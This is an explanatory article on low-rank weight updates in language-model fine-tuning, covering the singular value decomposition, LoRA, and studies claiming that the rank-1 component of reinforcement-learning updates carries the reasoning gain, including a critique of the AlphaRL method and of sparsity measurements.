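# Low-rank updates in fine-tuning: what the rank-1 component of a reinforcement-learning update carries, and where safety and instruction-following sit

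## What is a low-rank update, and how is a weight change taken apart?

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, most of which are stored in tables called weight matrices. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), then train it further on narrower material (fine-tuning), which changes the weight matrices again. A low-rank update is a change to a matrix that acts along only a few directions, so a short list of vectors can fully describe it, even when the matrix is large. Since 2021, engineers have forced updates to be low-rank to save memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers instead let training change the weights freely, kept only the strongest direction of the resulting change, and checked how much of what the model had learned remained.

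### Weights, starting models and kinds of training

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector x, a list of a few thousand numbers. A weight matrix W turns x into a new vector, h = Wx. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has several such matrices. Some belong to the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and the rest belong to the feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each token separately. A 4096 × 4096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights.

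The weight update, ΔW, is the trained matrix minus the same matrix in the starting model. The starting model is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which the training stage under study began, and it need not be a freshly pretrained model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the end product of one training stage, subtracting the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B from it, and also as the starting model of a later stage. A model's update therefore depends on which checkpoint is subtracted from it. If two or three stages of training lie between the checkpoints, ΔW is the sum of their updates, and the subtraction does not show how much each stage contributed.

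Three kinds of training recur in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions with written answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Distillation usually works the same way, except that another model, typically a stronger one, writes the answers. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text itself and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

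Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check a model's answers, for instance by comparing the final number of a solution with the known result, so it needs no written answers to train on. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question from the current model, and a rule-based verifier gives each answer a reward. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, and clips the size of each step.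 Some versions, such as the one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model.

Older methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO doesn't use one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO therefore needs many more samples per question, because it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with the other answers to the same question.

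### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of writing it as a sum of single-direction pieces in order of strength:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive numbers. The vectors uᵢ (left singular vectors) and vᵢ (right singular vectors) have length one, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. What a piece does becomes plain once the update acts on an input x:

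$$\Delta W x=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)\,u_i$$

The product vᵢᵀx is a single number, large when the input x points along vᵢ and zero when x is perpendicular to it. Multiplied by σᵢ, it gives the distance the output moves along uᵢ. The right singular vectors lie in the layer's input space and determine which inputs activate a piece, while the left singular vectors lie in its output space and determine the direction in which the output moves. Each piece depends only on the input's component along vᵢ and can move the output only back or forth along uᵢ.

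The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, r in the formula. This definition is exact and, for trained networks, not very informative, because the slightest noise turns a zero into a small positive number. A ΔW from ordinary fine-tuning can have full rank even if nearly all of its strength lies in a handful of pieces. Hence the use of softer measures. The overall size of the update is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is also the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. A piece's energy share is its own squared singular value divided by that sum of squares. The effective rank estimates over how many directions the energy spreads, and one common version is the inverse participation ratio:

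$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

This equals n when there are n equal singular values, and 1 when there is only one. Other definitions give somewhat different figures, which is a problem when a paper doesn't state which one it uses. For example, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls the effective rank of RLVR updates "substantial" but gives no formula for it.

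The rank-1 component of an update is its first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to ΔW in Frobenius norm. The rest of ΔW is the remainder, which Ye and colleagues call the "non-rank-1 components". A rank-1 model is the starting model plus the rank-1 component of each matrix's update. Each matrix has its own direction, so a model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer has 224 of them. Cai and colleagues' term "rank-1%" instead refers to the top one per cent of the pieces, or about 40 directions in a matrix with 4096 singular values.

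There is one more step before anyone tests a rank-1 model. Both groups multiply the rank-1 component until its size equals that of the full update:

$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)}=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta W^{(1)}\rVert_F}\;\Delta W^{(1)}$$

Ye and colleagues use the Frobenius norm here, as above, while Cai and colleagues write "L2 norm", which for a matrix often means the largest singular value alone. With that norm, the fraction would always equal 1 and the rescaling would do nothing, so Cai and colleagues must also mean the Frobenius norm.

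### A worked example

A 97 × 97 update might have one singular value of 2 and 96 singular values of 1. Its leading direction is then twice as strong as any other. The squared singular values add up to 4 + 96 = 100, so the Frobenius norm is 10. The rank-1 component has a norm of 2, which is 20% of the full norm, but it holds only 4/100, or 4%, of the energy. The effective rank is 100² / (16 + 96), or about 89 out of 97, and keeping 90% of the energy would take 87 directions. Rescaling the rank-1 component to the norm of the full update multiplies its strength by 5, from 2 to 10.

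Compare an update of nearly the same total size whose first singular value is 9.8 and whose other 96 are 0.2 each.

| | 2, then 96 of 1 | 9.8, then 96 of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 97 | 97 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | about 10 |
| Rank-1 share of the norm | 20% | 98% |
| Rank-1 energy share | 4% | 96% |
| Effective rank | about 89 | about 1.1 |
| Rescaling factor | 5 | 1.02 |
| Distance from the rank-1 model to the fully trained one | 12.6 | 2.0 |

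Both matrices have a clear leading direction and full rank, but only the second is low-rank in any useful sense. The first is more like the updates that reinforcement learning produces. Cai and colleagues measured the rank-1 component's share of the update norm at 19.3% for training with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. A matrix with exactly that share would have an energy share of just under 4%.

In the first example, the starting model is at a distance of 10 from the fully trained model, which is the size of the update. The rescaled rank-1 model is further away, at 12.6, as the last row of the table shows. The remainder contributes 96 to the squared distance, and the leading direction, now 8 units too strong, contributes 64. Distance between weights is a poor guide to difference in behaviour, and if the rescaled model reasons as well as the fully trained one, most of that distance is irrelevant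 to reasoning. But there is no particular reason to expect the model's other behaviour to stay the same. An experimenter who builds this model both removes the remainder and amplifies the leading direction several times over, so a fall in some other ability could come from either change.

### LoRA: low rank by construction

Engineers can also impose a low rank before training begins. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the pretrained matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer's effective weights became W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r, which the engineer picks in advance. Training starts with random entries in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. After training, engineers can add BA into W, so that the finished model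 runs no slower than the original.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at r = 1, A and B have 4096 entries each, so a low-rank update has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 2,048. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a stored fine-tuned checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by training only two kinds of attention matrix at r = 4.

Hu and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". They drew on *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which measured how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. The study treated all of a model's weights as one long vector, restricted changes in that vector to a small, randomly chosen subspace, and looked for the smallest subspace that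 still gave 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, about 200 adjustable numbers were enough on a task of recognising paraphrases.

That result concerns the number of adjustable values, not matrix rank. A single random direction in the space of all weights, split back into the individual matrices, will in general give every matrix a full-rank change. Training could therefore follow one straight line in that space and produce a ΔW of any rank. Hu and colleagues themselves conjectured that the weight change would also be low-rank, and they tested this separately.

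Low ranks did well in their test. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, GPT-3 with adapters on its query and value matrices (two of the four attention matrices) scored 73.4% at r = 1 and 73.5% at r = 64. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 91.3% and 91.4% at the same ranks. One direction was not enough when only the query matrices had adapters, as WikiSQL accuracy was 68.8% at r = 1 and 70.5% at r = 4.

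Hu and colleagues also compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 trained from the same pretrained model. The top directions overlapped considerably but the others did not, so they suggested that the others "potentially contain mostly random noises". The idea that everything beyond the leading direction might be noise is therefore older than the work on RLVR. However, the evidence for it came from supervised tasks, and each adapter was scored on the task it was trained on, which cannot reveal effects on anything else. Hu and colleagues also did not expect small ranks to be enough for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

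A LoRA adapter with r = 1 and a rank-1 component have the same algebraic form, a column vector times a row vector, but they are produced differently. The adapter is the entire trained update, and the optimiser was limited to rank 1 at every step. The rank-1 component was learned together with the rest of a larger update, which the experimenter later deletes. Success with one therefore doesn't prove that the other will work.

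### Measuring instruction-following and safety

Reasoning benchmarks mostly consist of problems with known answers, so they need little explanation. Tests for other abilities need more because they measure less than their names suggest.

IFEval is the standard test of instruction-following in this literature. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, an answer entirely in JSON, or a fixed closing phrase. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because readers may disagree about whether a response follows them. A high score therefore means that a model follows explicit constraints on form, but it is little evidence of whether the model understands what a user wants.

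IFEval also yields four scores. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after removing markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This allows for an opening pleasantry but lets some real failures through. Both can be calculated per instruction or per prompt, and a prompt passes only if the model follows all its instructions. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions and passed 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring. That gap of almost seven points is as large as some of the effects studied in research on rank-1 models, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same score. Ye and colleagues report the strict per-instruction score.

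Because a program can check these constraints, a developer can also use them as rewards. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists RLVR among the methods researchers have tried for making models follow instructions more precisely. RLVR therefore doesn't inherently conflict with instruction-following. If a model gets worse at IFEval after training on mathematics, the cause may be that its rewards didn't cover instruction-following, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

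"Safety" covers at least two abilities. One is identifying the safe answer, such as picking the right option out of four when asked what to do after a child swallows bleach. The other is refusing harmful requests, such as a request for an email that tricks pensioners out of their bank details. A model can have either ability without the other. It may answer every multiple-choice question about such fraud correctly and still write the email, or it may refuse anything that mentions poison and still get first-aid questions wrong. The first ability resembles general knowledge, so it probably moves with scores on knowledge tests. Refusal is a disposition to act in a certain way on certain requests, so measuring it requires making those requests and reading what the model writes. Whether a multiple-choice safety score falls or holds steady is therefore only weak evidence about refusals.

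### Two questions

Cai and colleagues report that the rank-1 component of a reinforcement-learning update, after rescaling, recovers over 99% of the reasoning gain. Ye and colleagues conclude that safety, world knowledge and instruction-following depend on the rest of the update.

At the first step of RLVR, the weight change ΔW is zero, so everything the model can do comes from its starting weights. An instruction-tuned model can already follow instructions and refuse some requests at that point. If a rank-1 model then does worse, the remainder of the update may have contained something the ability needed. Alternatively, the ability may have been in the starting weights all along, and applying the leading direction at five times its trained strength may have damaged it.

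## How much of the reasoning gain does the rank-1 component carry?

Cai and colleagues report that their rank-1 models reached, on average, 99.17% of the reasoning performance of the fully trained models. They also found that the same operation severely degrades models trained by supervised fine-tuning, and they used the rank-1 result to develop AlphaRL, a method for shortening reinforcement learning. The finding holds up fairly well, but it is narrower than the percentage suggests. The percentage measures total performance rather than the gain from training, and the experiment strongly amplifies the direction it keeps.

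### The models and the tests

The main experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Cai and colleagues took two of the reinforcement-learning models ready-made. These were Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, trained with PPO (an older algorithm that uses a second network), and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero, trained with Dr. GRPO, which drops some of GRPO's normalisation. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base themselves with GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The training set was about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also applied DAPO to a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, to GLM-4-9B, to a Llama 3.1 model that had first gone through SFT, and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which could already reason at length. The largest model was DAPO-Qwen-32B. They stopped their own RL runs when the average reward had not improved for five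 steps in a row.

Cai and colleagues report 8 models and 7 algorithms in the abstract of their latest manuscript, but 13 models and 10 algorithms in its introduction and in the official conference abstract. Four of the ten training methods listed in the appendix are comparisons: SFT, ordinary distillation, on-policy distillation and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. The effect is absent for two of these four. The other six methods are kinds of reinforcement learning. One is a self-play method for games, and three (GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO) are closely related.

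The six benchmarks all test reasoning, and five of them are mathematical or quantitative. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 exams from an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, GSM8K has school word problems, Minerva has harder quantitative questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. For the main AlphaRL comparison, Cai and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and averaged the accuracy, which reduces noise in the scores on short exams like AIME. A rank-1 model could match the trained model on all six benchmarks and still do much worse on other tasks, as Ye and colleagues found for most of the models they tested.

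### What the 99.17% is a percentage of

The abstract speaks of recovering over 99% of "performance gains". But the measure that Cai and colleagues define, relative accuracy, doesn't involve the gain at all. It divides the rank-1 model's score by the fully trained model's score:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{rank-1}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

The share of the gain would be

$$G=\frac{A_{\text{rank-1}}-A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{start}}}=1-\frac{1-R}{1-s},\qquad s=\frac{A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

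where s is the relative accuracy of the starting model with no update whatever. If training raises a score from 60 to 80 and the rank-1 model scores 70, its relative accuracy is 87.5%, although it has recovered only half the gain. A model that has recovered nothing still gets 75%.

This correction lowers the rank-1 model's share of the gain by a few points, so "nearly all of the gain" is a fair summary but "over 99% of the gain" is too strong. The tables don't give the starting models' scores, but the scores after 5% of training can be used to estimate s. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 35.45 over the six benchmarks at that point and 53.38 after full DAPO training, which gives a relative accuracy of 66%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started with much more ability, the scores were 60.69 and 73.65, or 82%. With these values as stand-ins for s, a relative accuracy of 99.17% means that the rank-1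 model recovered about 97.5% of the gain in the first case and 95.3% in the second. The real starting models presumably scored a little lower, which would raise both shares slightly.

The correction matters much more when relative accuracy is in the middle of the range, and several of the comparison figures are.

### The same operation on other kinds of training

Cai and colleagues built rank-1 models from five kinds of training and tested them on MATH-500. They also built models that kept more directions, from the top 1% to the top 90%. Each rescaling factor in the table below is one divided by the rank-1 share of the norm.

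| Training | Average size of update | Rank-1 share of the norm | Implied rescaling | Relative accuracy: rank-1 | Top 1% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 8.8 | 62.25% | 71.5% | 88.25% | 93.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.25% | 89.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 3% | 12.25% | 46.75% |
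| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 23.25% |

The figures in the DAPO row are all exactly 100%, which is odd because Cai and colleagues also say that rank-1 models from DAPO, GRPO and RLOO can beat the fully trained ones. They may have capped the figures at 100%.

The two lowest rows are the best known in the literature, and they are easy to misread. The rescaled leading direction of the SFT update must have broken the model, rather than just adding nothing, because a model with no update at all would do far better than 2.5%. Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting model for the SFT run, scored 62.25 on MATH-500 after only 5% of DAPO training, and it is very unlikely to have started near zero. The 2.5% therefore does not measure how much of what SFT taught is carried by that direction.

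Update size is an obvious possible explanation. The average SFT update in the table is about a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, and the distillation update is about two thousand times as large. (The main text gives the gap as "one to two orders of magnitude", which doesn't fit the table, although rounding makes the 0.01 imprecise.) After rescaling, the experimenter adds a single direction of size 10.75 to the SFT model and one of size 0.01 to the DAPO model. A change that small can hardly damage the DAPO model. Even if the direction were useless, the model would probably score about as well as the starting model, which already scores high on MATH-500.

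The rank-1 results in the table get worse with each increase in update size. They don't follow the rank-1 share of the norm, since ordinary distillation has a larger share than DPO (12.6% against 11.42%) but a far worse result. This pattern is what we would expect if update size explained much of the contrast, but five rows are too few to establish a general rule, and the distilled model had a different starting model from the rest. A fairer comparison would test the SFT direction at several strengths, including the strength it had in training.

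Size doesn't explain everything, though. The top half of the singular values always holds at least half of the energy, so the rescaling factor for the top 50% can't exceed √2, or about 1.4. SFT still gets only 12.25% there, so amplification can't be the main cause. What SFT learned depends on many directions acting together. Even the last tenth of the directions matters, perhaps because the SFT update is so large that this tenth could have a size of up to 3.4, hundreds of times that of the entire DAPO update.

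Without the starting model's score, we can't tell whether the relative accuracies for DPO and on-policy distillation, 62.25% and 56.4%, reflect any recovery of the gain. In the appendix, Cai and colleagues take both as cases of low-rank structure outside reinforcement learning. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B-Base. If that model scored 60 and the DPO model 80, the starting model's relative accuracy would be 75%, so the DPO rank-1 model would have recovered none of the gain and lost some of the original ability. The table does show that relative accuracy rises steadily for both methods as more directions are added back. Their rank-1 components are clearly not enough, whereas DAPO's is.

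### Other directions and other strengths

The reasoning gain depends on which direction is added, even though the update is small and the starting model already has much of the ability. Cai and colleagues also added lower-ranked components of the update to the starting model, one at a time. The first component did best by a clear margin, and performance declined gradually as the singular values fell, so the order that the SVD gives is informative about reasoning.

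In the same test, several other components with fairly large singular values also improved reasoning substantially on their own, though they were weaker than the first. Cai and colleagues infer that these components have largely the same effect, even though their directions are perpendicular. If so, the rest of the update also contains reasoning ability, and the first component is the best of several partial substitutes. Their experiments test whether the first component is sufficient. Testing whether it's necessary would require deleting it, keeping everything else and measuring how far the score falls, and they don't report doing this.

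Cai and colleagues extracted the rank-1 component at successive checkpoints of a training run. The early rank-1 models did slightly worse than the full models at the same checkpoints, and the later ones matched them. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients point in scattered directions at first and settle later, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

They then varied the strength of the rank-1 component. If α is the factor that brings it to the size of the full update, the added component was

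$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)}=\lambda\,\alpha\,\Delta W^{(1)}$$

with λ = 1 as the standard setting. Performance rose quickly with λ and then levelled off, with its best value near λ = 0.7. The standard setting is therefore somewhat stronger than it needs to be for reasoning. That may be relevant to the losses on other tasks, since a smaller dose of the same direction would have done at least as well on the benchmarks that motivated it.

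### An amplified direction

The rank-1 shares of the norm in the first table show how λ = 0.7 compares with the strength the direction had in training. They also confirm that Cai and colleagues' "L2 norm" is the Frobenius norm, since every share would be 100% under the spectral norm.

For DAPO the share is 19.3%, so the standard rank-1 model uses its direction at about 5.2 times the trained strength. The 19.3% is an average over matrices, and the factor for a particular matrix may be much higher or lower. The average of the factors is at least 5.2, because the mean of 1/x is never smaller than 1 divided by the mean of x. The best setting, λ = 0.7, is still about 3.6 times the trained strength. Plain truncation, which keeps the rank-1 component exactly as training left it, corresponds to λ of about 0.19, well below the best setting. Ye and colleagues, who use the same rescaling, say that without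 it the rank-1 component would be too small to take effect, because nearly all the energy lies in the tail of smaller singular values.

With this rescaling, a rank-1 model could recover the full reasoning gain even if the first piece supplies only a small part of that gain in the trained model. Suppose, as a simple approximation, that each piece of the update adds to reasoning in proportion to its strength, and that the effects add up. If the first piece supplies a fraction p of the total effect at its trained strength, the rescaled rank-1 model gets 5.2p, so full recovery requires p to be only about 19%. The remainder would then supply the other 81% of the improvement in the trained model, but an experimenter who deleted it and turned up the first piece would see no loss.

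Real accuracy levels off instead of rising linearly, as the test with λ shows, so the 19% is not an estimate. But the example shows that the rank-1 component can recover the full gain when amplified even if the remainder produces most of the gain in the trained model. We would also expect full recovery if the larger components all push towards the same behaviour, which is how Cai and colleagues interpret their test of single directions. The experiment doesn't show that the rank-1 component "contains" the reasoning gain, or that everything else is noise for reasoning.

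The rescaling weakens the central finding less than this may suggest, because the factor α is one number per matrix and contains no information about mathematics. Everything specific in the rank-1 model comes from the vectors u₁ and v₁, which contain far fewer numbers than the full matrix. It is surprising that a model can reason about as well as the fully trained one with so little of the update, and amplification doesn't make this less surprising, since amplifying a useless direction wouldn't help. The finding is that reinforcement learning produces one direction per matrix that is sufficient for the reasoning gain when it is strong enough.

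Results from a second group, Ye and colleagues, offer some support. They paused GRPO every ten steps, kept only the rank-1 component of the accumulated update, and resumed training from there. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, both models they tried ended with test accuracy only slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

### Twenty tokens, and a game of poker

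It's less surprising that such a small change is enough if the starting model can already do most of the reasoning and just tends to begin badly. To look for signs of this, Cai and colleagues had the RL-trained model write a solution, always choosing its most probable token. They then fed the solution to the starting model one token at a time and noted where its first choice differed. These disagreements were much rarer for RL-trained models than for models after SFT or distillation. Many were openings such as "Alright" and "Let", or turning points such as "But" and "Wait". Adding the rank-1 component alone removed a large part of the disagreement.

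In a second experiment, they cut off the rank-1 model's solutions after the first few tokens and had the unmodified starting model continue them. Given only 20 tokens, roughly the first sentence, the starting model came close to the performance of the fully trained model. In one printed example, a geometry problem, the starting model begins "To solve the problem" and gets the area of a triangle wrong. The fully trained model and the rank-1 model both begin "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and reach the correct answer, 8.

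So the rank-1 component, at least on these problems, works largely by putting the model into a different way of working at the start. Such a switch plausibly needs little capacity, and certainly less than new mathematical knowledge would. The experiment doesn't show why the 20 tokens help. They might contain a useful first thought about the particular problem, or any conversational opening might be enough. Giving the starting model the same stock sentence before every problem would distinguish the two explanations.

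The test furthest from the usual mathematics training used games. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play against itself, then measured how often it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. It won 3% of the time after 5% of training and 65% by the end. The corresponding rank-1 models won 2% and 62%. Because the model could barely win at the start, relative accuracy and the share of the gain are nearly the same here, at about 95%. This makes the poker run one of the cleaner tests of the claim, though the result is a little lower than the headline figure. Cai and colleagues report no margins of error, so the three-point gap between the final models may be chance.

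Although the same run trained the model on games, its MATH-500 score rose from 45% early in training to 77% at the end. The rank-1 model also scored 77%, so what the direction encodes here isn't tied to the training task. That fits the idea of a general shift in how the model approaches problems. But the result is still about reasoning. A program can check both poker wins and solutions to equations, and neither measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

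### AlphaRL: predicting the end of training

If one direction per matrix is enough, and if it moves in a regular way during training, then it should be possible to stop early and calculate where it would have ended up. AlphaRL is an attempt to do this. At each early checkpoint t, it takes the output vector of the rank-1 component at its rescaled strength,

$$\hat u^{(t)}=\alpha^{(t)}\sigma_1^{(t)}u_1^{(t)}$$

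and pairs it with the checkpoint's relative accuracy on MATH-500. A regression (partial least squares with a single component) then finds the one combination of the vector's entries that best tracks accuracy, and fits a straight line between the two. AlphaRL runs the line backwards: it sets the accuracy to 1, solves for the output vector that should go with it, multiplies this by the input vector v₁, and adds the product to the starting model. It does this separately for every matrix.

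The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B-Base, and the others are for DAPO on other models.

| Model or algorithm | 10% of training | With AlphaRL | 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.55 | 46.47 | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 |
| GRPO | 39.36 | 43.43 | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 |
| RLOO | 39.89 | 43.74 | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 |
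| Qwen3-14B-Base | 46.99 | 49.98 | 54.56 | 59.18 | 60.87 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43.58 | 48.68 | 53.92 | 58.89 | 59.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.32 | 64.73 | 69.74 | 73.34 | 73.65 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 40.19 | 43.72 | 51.46 | 56.75 | 56.83 |

Using the first 10% of training, AlphaRL brings the 8-billion-weight model to about the performance that ordinary training reaches at 40%. It does slightly better than that with DAPO and slightly worse with the other two algorithms. Using the first 40%, it comes close to the fully trained model, which is the basis for the advertised 2.5-times speedup (1 / 0.4 = 2.5).

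The claim that AlphaRL keeps about 96% of the final performance again makes the weaker cases look better than they are. For RLOO, the ordinary checkpoint at 40% of training already had 91% of the final score. AlphaRL raised this to just over 95%, closing a little under half of the remaining gap. It closed about two-thirds of the gap for GRPO and practically all of it for DAPO on the same model. These fractions are approximate because a few of the printed averages differ by several tenths of a point from the mean of the six scores beside them. The method clearly gets something useful from early checkpoints, but how much depends on the algorithm.

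Two features of the design limit how well the scores measure prediction. The first is the target accuracy used in the fit. Relative accuracy is accuracy divided by that of the fully trained model, so on the natural reading the fit requires the final score of the run that AlphaRL is supposed to make unnecessary. A developer in the middle of training would have to guess that score. If "accuracy of 1" instead means a perfect score on MATH-500, the method extrapolates to a point that the real run never reaches. MATH-500 is also one of the six benchmarks in the average. In the self-play run, AlphaRL at 60% of training scored 81% on MATH-500, while the fully trained model scored 77%. That is useful for getting a better model, but it isn't an accurate prediction of the last checkpoint.

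The second is the evidence that the direction moves linearly. Cai and colleagues measure this with R², the proportion of the variation in accuracy that the fitted line explains, and report an average of 0.914 in one place and a value above 0.96 in another. However, they calculate it on the same checkpoints they used to fit the line. Because each vector has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints, partial least squares could fit accuracy almost perfectly even if the entries were random. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of linearity by itself.

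Another of their experiments suggests that the R² isn't meaningless. They ranked the matrices by R² and added rank-1 updates to only about a third of them at a time. Performance fell as they moved from the third with the highest R² to those with lower values. The high values tended to come from feed-forward matrices in the middle and upper layers, and the low values from attention matrices. Their predictions of checkpoints outside the fit are stronger evidence, with a reported average error below 5%.

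An outside test of AlphaRL was less favourable. *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks, after 250 training steps each. AlphaRL averaged 21.6 against GRPO's 23.1 for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, and 25.0 against 26.3 for the 14-billion-weight one. It also scored lower at 3 billion weights, and higher only at 1.5 billion. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own and limited answers to 4,096 tokens, compared with 20,480 for Cai and colleagues, so this isn't a strict replication. They also seem to have swapped the citations for AlphaRL and another extrapolation method. Even if they swapped the results too, GRPO still scored higher at 7 and 14 billion weights, by smaller margins.

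They attribute the poor performance to the assumption of linear movement, which failed for more than half of the parameter updates they examined. That would be a problem for AlphaRL but not for the rank-1 result, because only AlphaRL needs the leading direction to move predictably as well as to be sufficient. Extrapolation can also work without a rank-1 component. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains over standard training from extrapolating the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, without decomposing the weights.

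## Is the RL update itself low-rank, or only its useful part?

Reinforcement-learning updates have almost full rank in the ordinary mathematical sense, even though Cai and colleagues found that one direction per matrix is enough for the reasoning gain. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated the rank of the updates in four models, each trained with a different method, and the averages lay between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They also found that most individual weights hadn't changed. These findings are compatible because an update matrix can leave most weights unchanged, have almost full rank, and still contain a single direction that is enough for the reasoning gain.

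### Few weights, nearly all directions

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of public checkpoints from before and after the RL stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Their definition of RL includes DPO and several related methods. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had over 8,000 steps of training, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes were spread about evenly across layers and matrix types, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

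Sparsity (few changed entries) and low rank are independent. The identity matrix is very sparse, with zeros everywhere off its diagonal, but it has full rank. A matrix filled with ones has no zeros and a rank of 1. If training changes a fifth of the entries in a 4096 × 4096 matrix, each row has about 800 changes, in positions that differ from row to row. The update then has full rank unless some rows happen to be exact linear combinations of others. The rank was therefore almost bound to be near 100% of the maximum, and it doesn't measure how strong each direction is.

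Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights is enough. They recorded which weights a full run had changed, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with the same data and settings while freezing all the other weights. They did this for DPO and PRIME, an on-policy method that also rewards intermediate steps. The partly frozen models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 over five tests for DPO and scoring 72.2 against 69.8 on MATH-500 for PRIME.

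The two PRIME models also matched at 90.5% of their weights, and at all of them under a tolerance ten times looser, so Mukherjee and colleagues describe them as nearly identical. But about 80% of the weights match automatically, because they had not changed in the full run and were frozen in the second. Only about half of the other 20% match at the stricter tolerance. The scores are better evidence, and they show that freezing the 80% does no harm on these tests. A developer can't use this to save training, though, because finding out which weights to train takes a finished run.

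Sparsity isn't specific to reinforcement learning either. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model made little difference (68.8% against 69.8%).

### Most of the sparsity comes from rounding

"Unchanged" here means unchanged in the published file. Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. During training, the optimiser normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 for the model's computations. A change too small to reach the next bfloat16 number is lost in the rounding.

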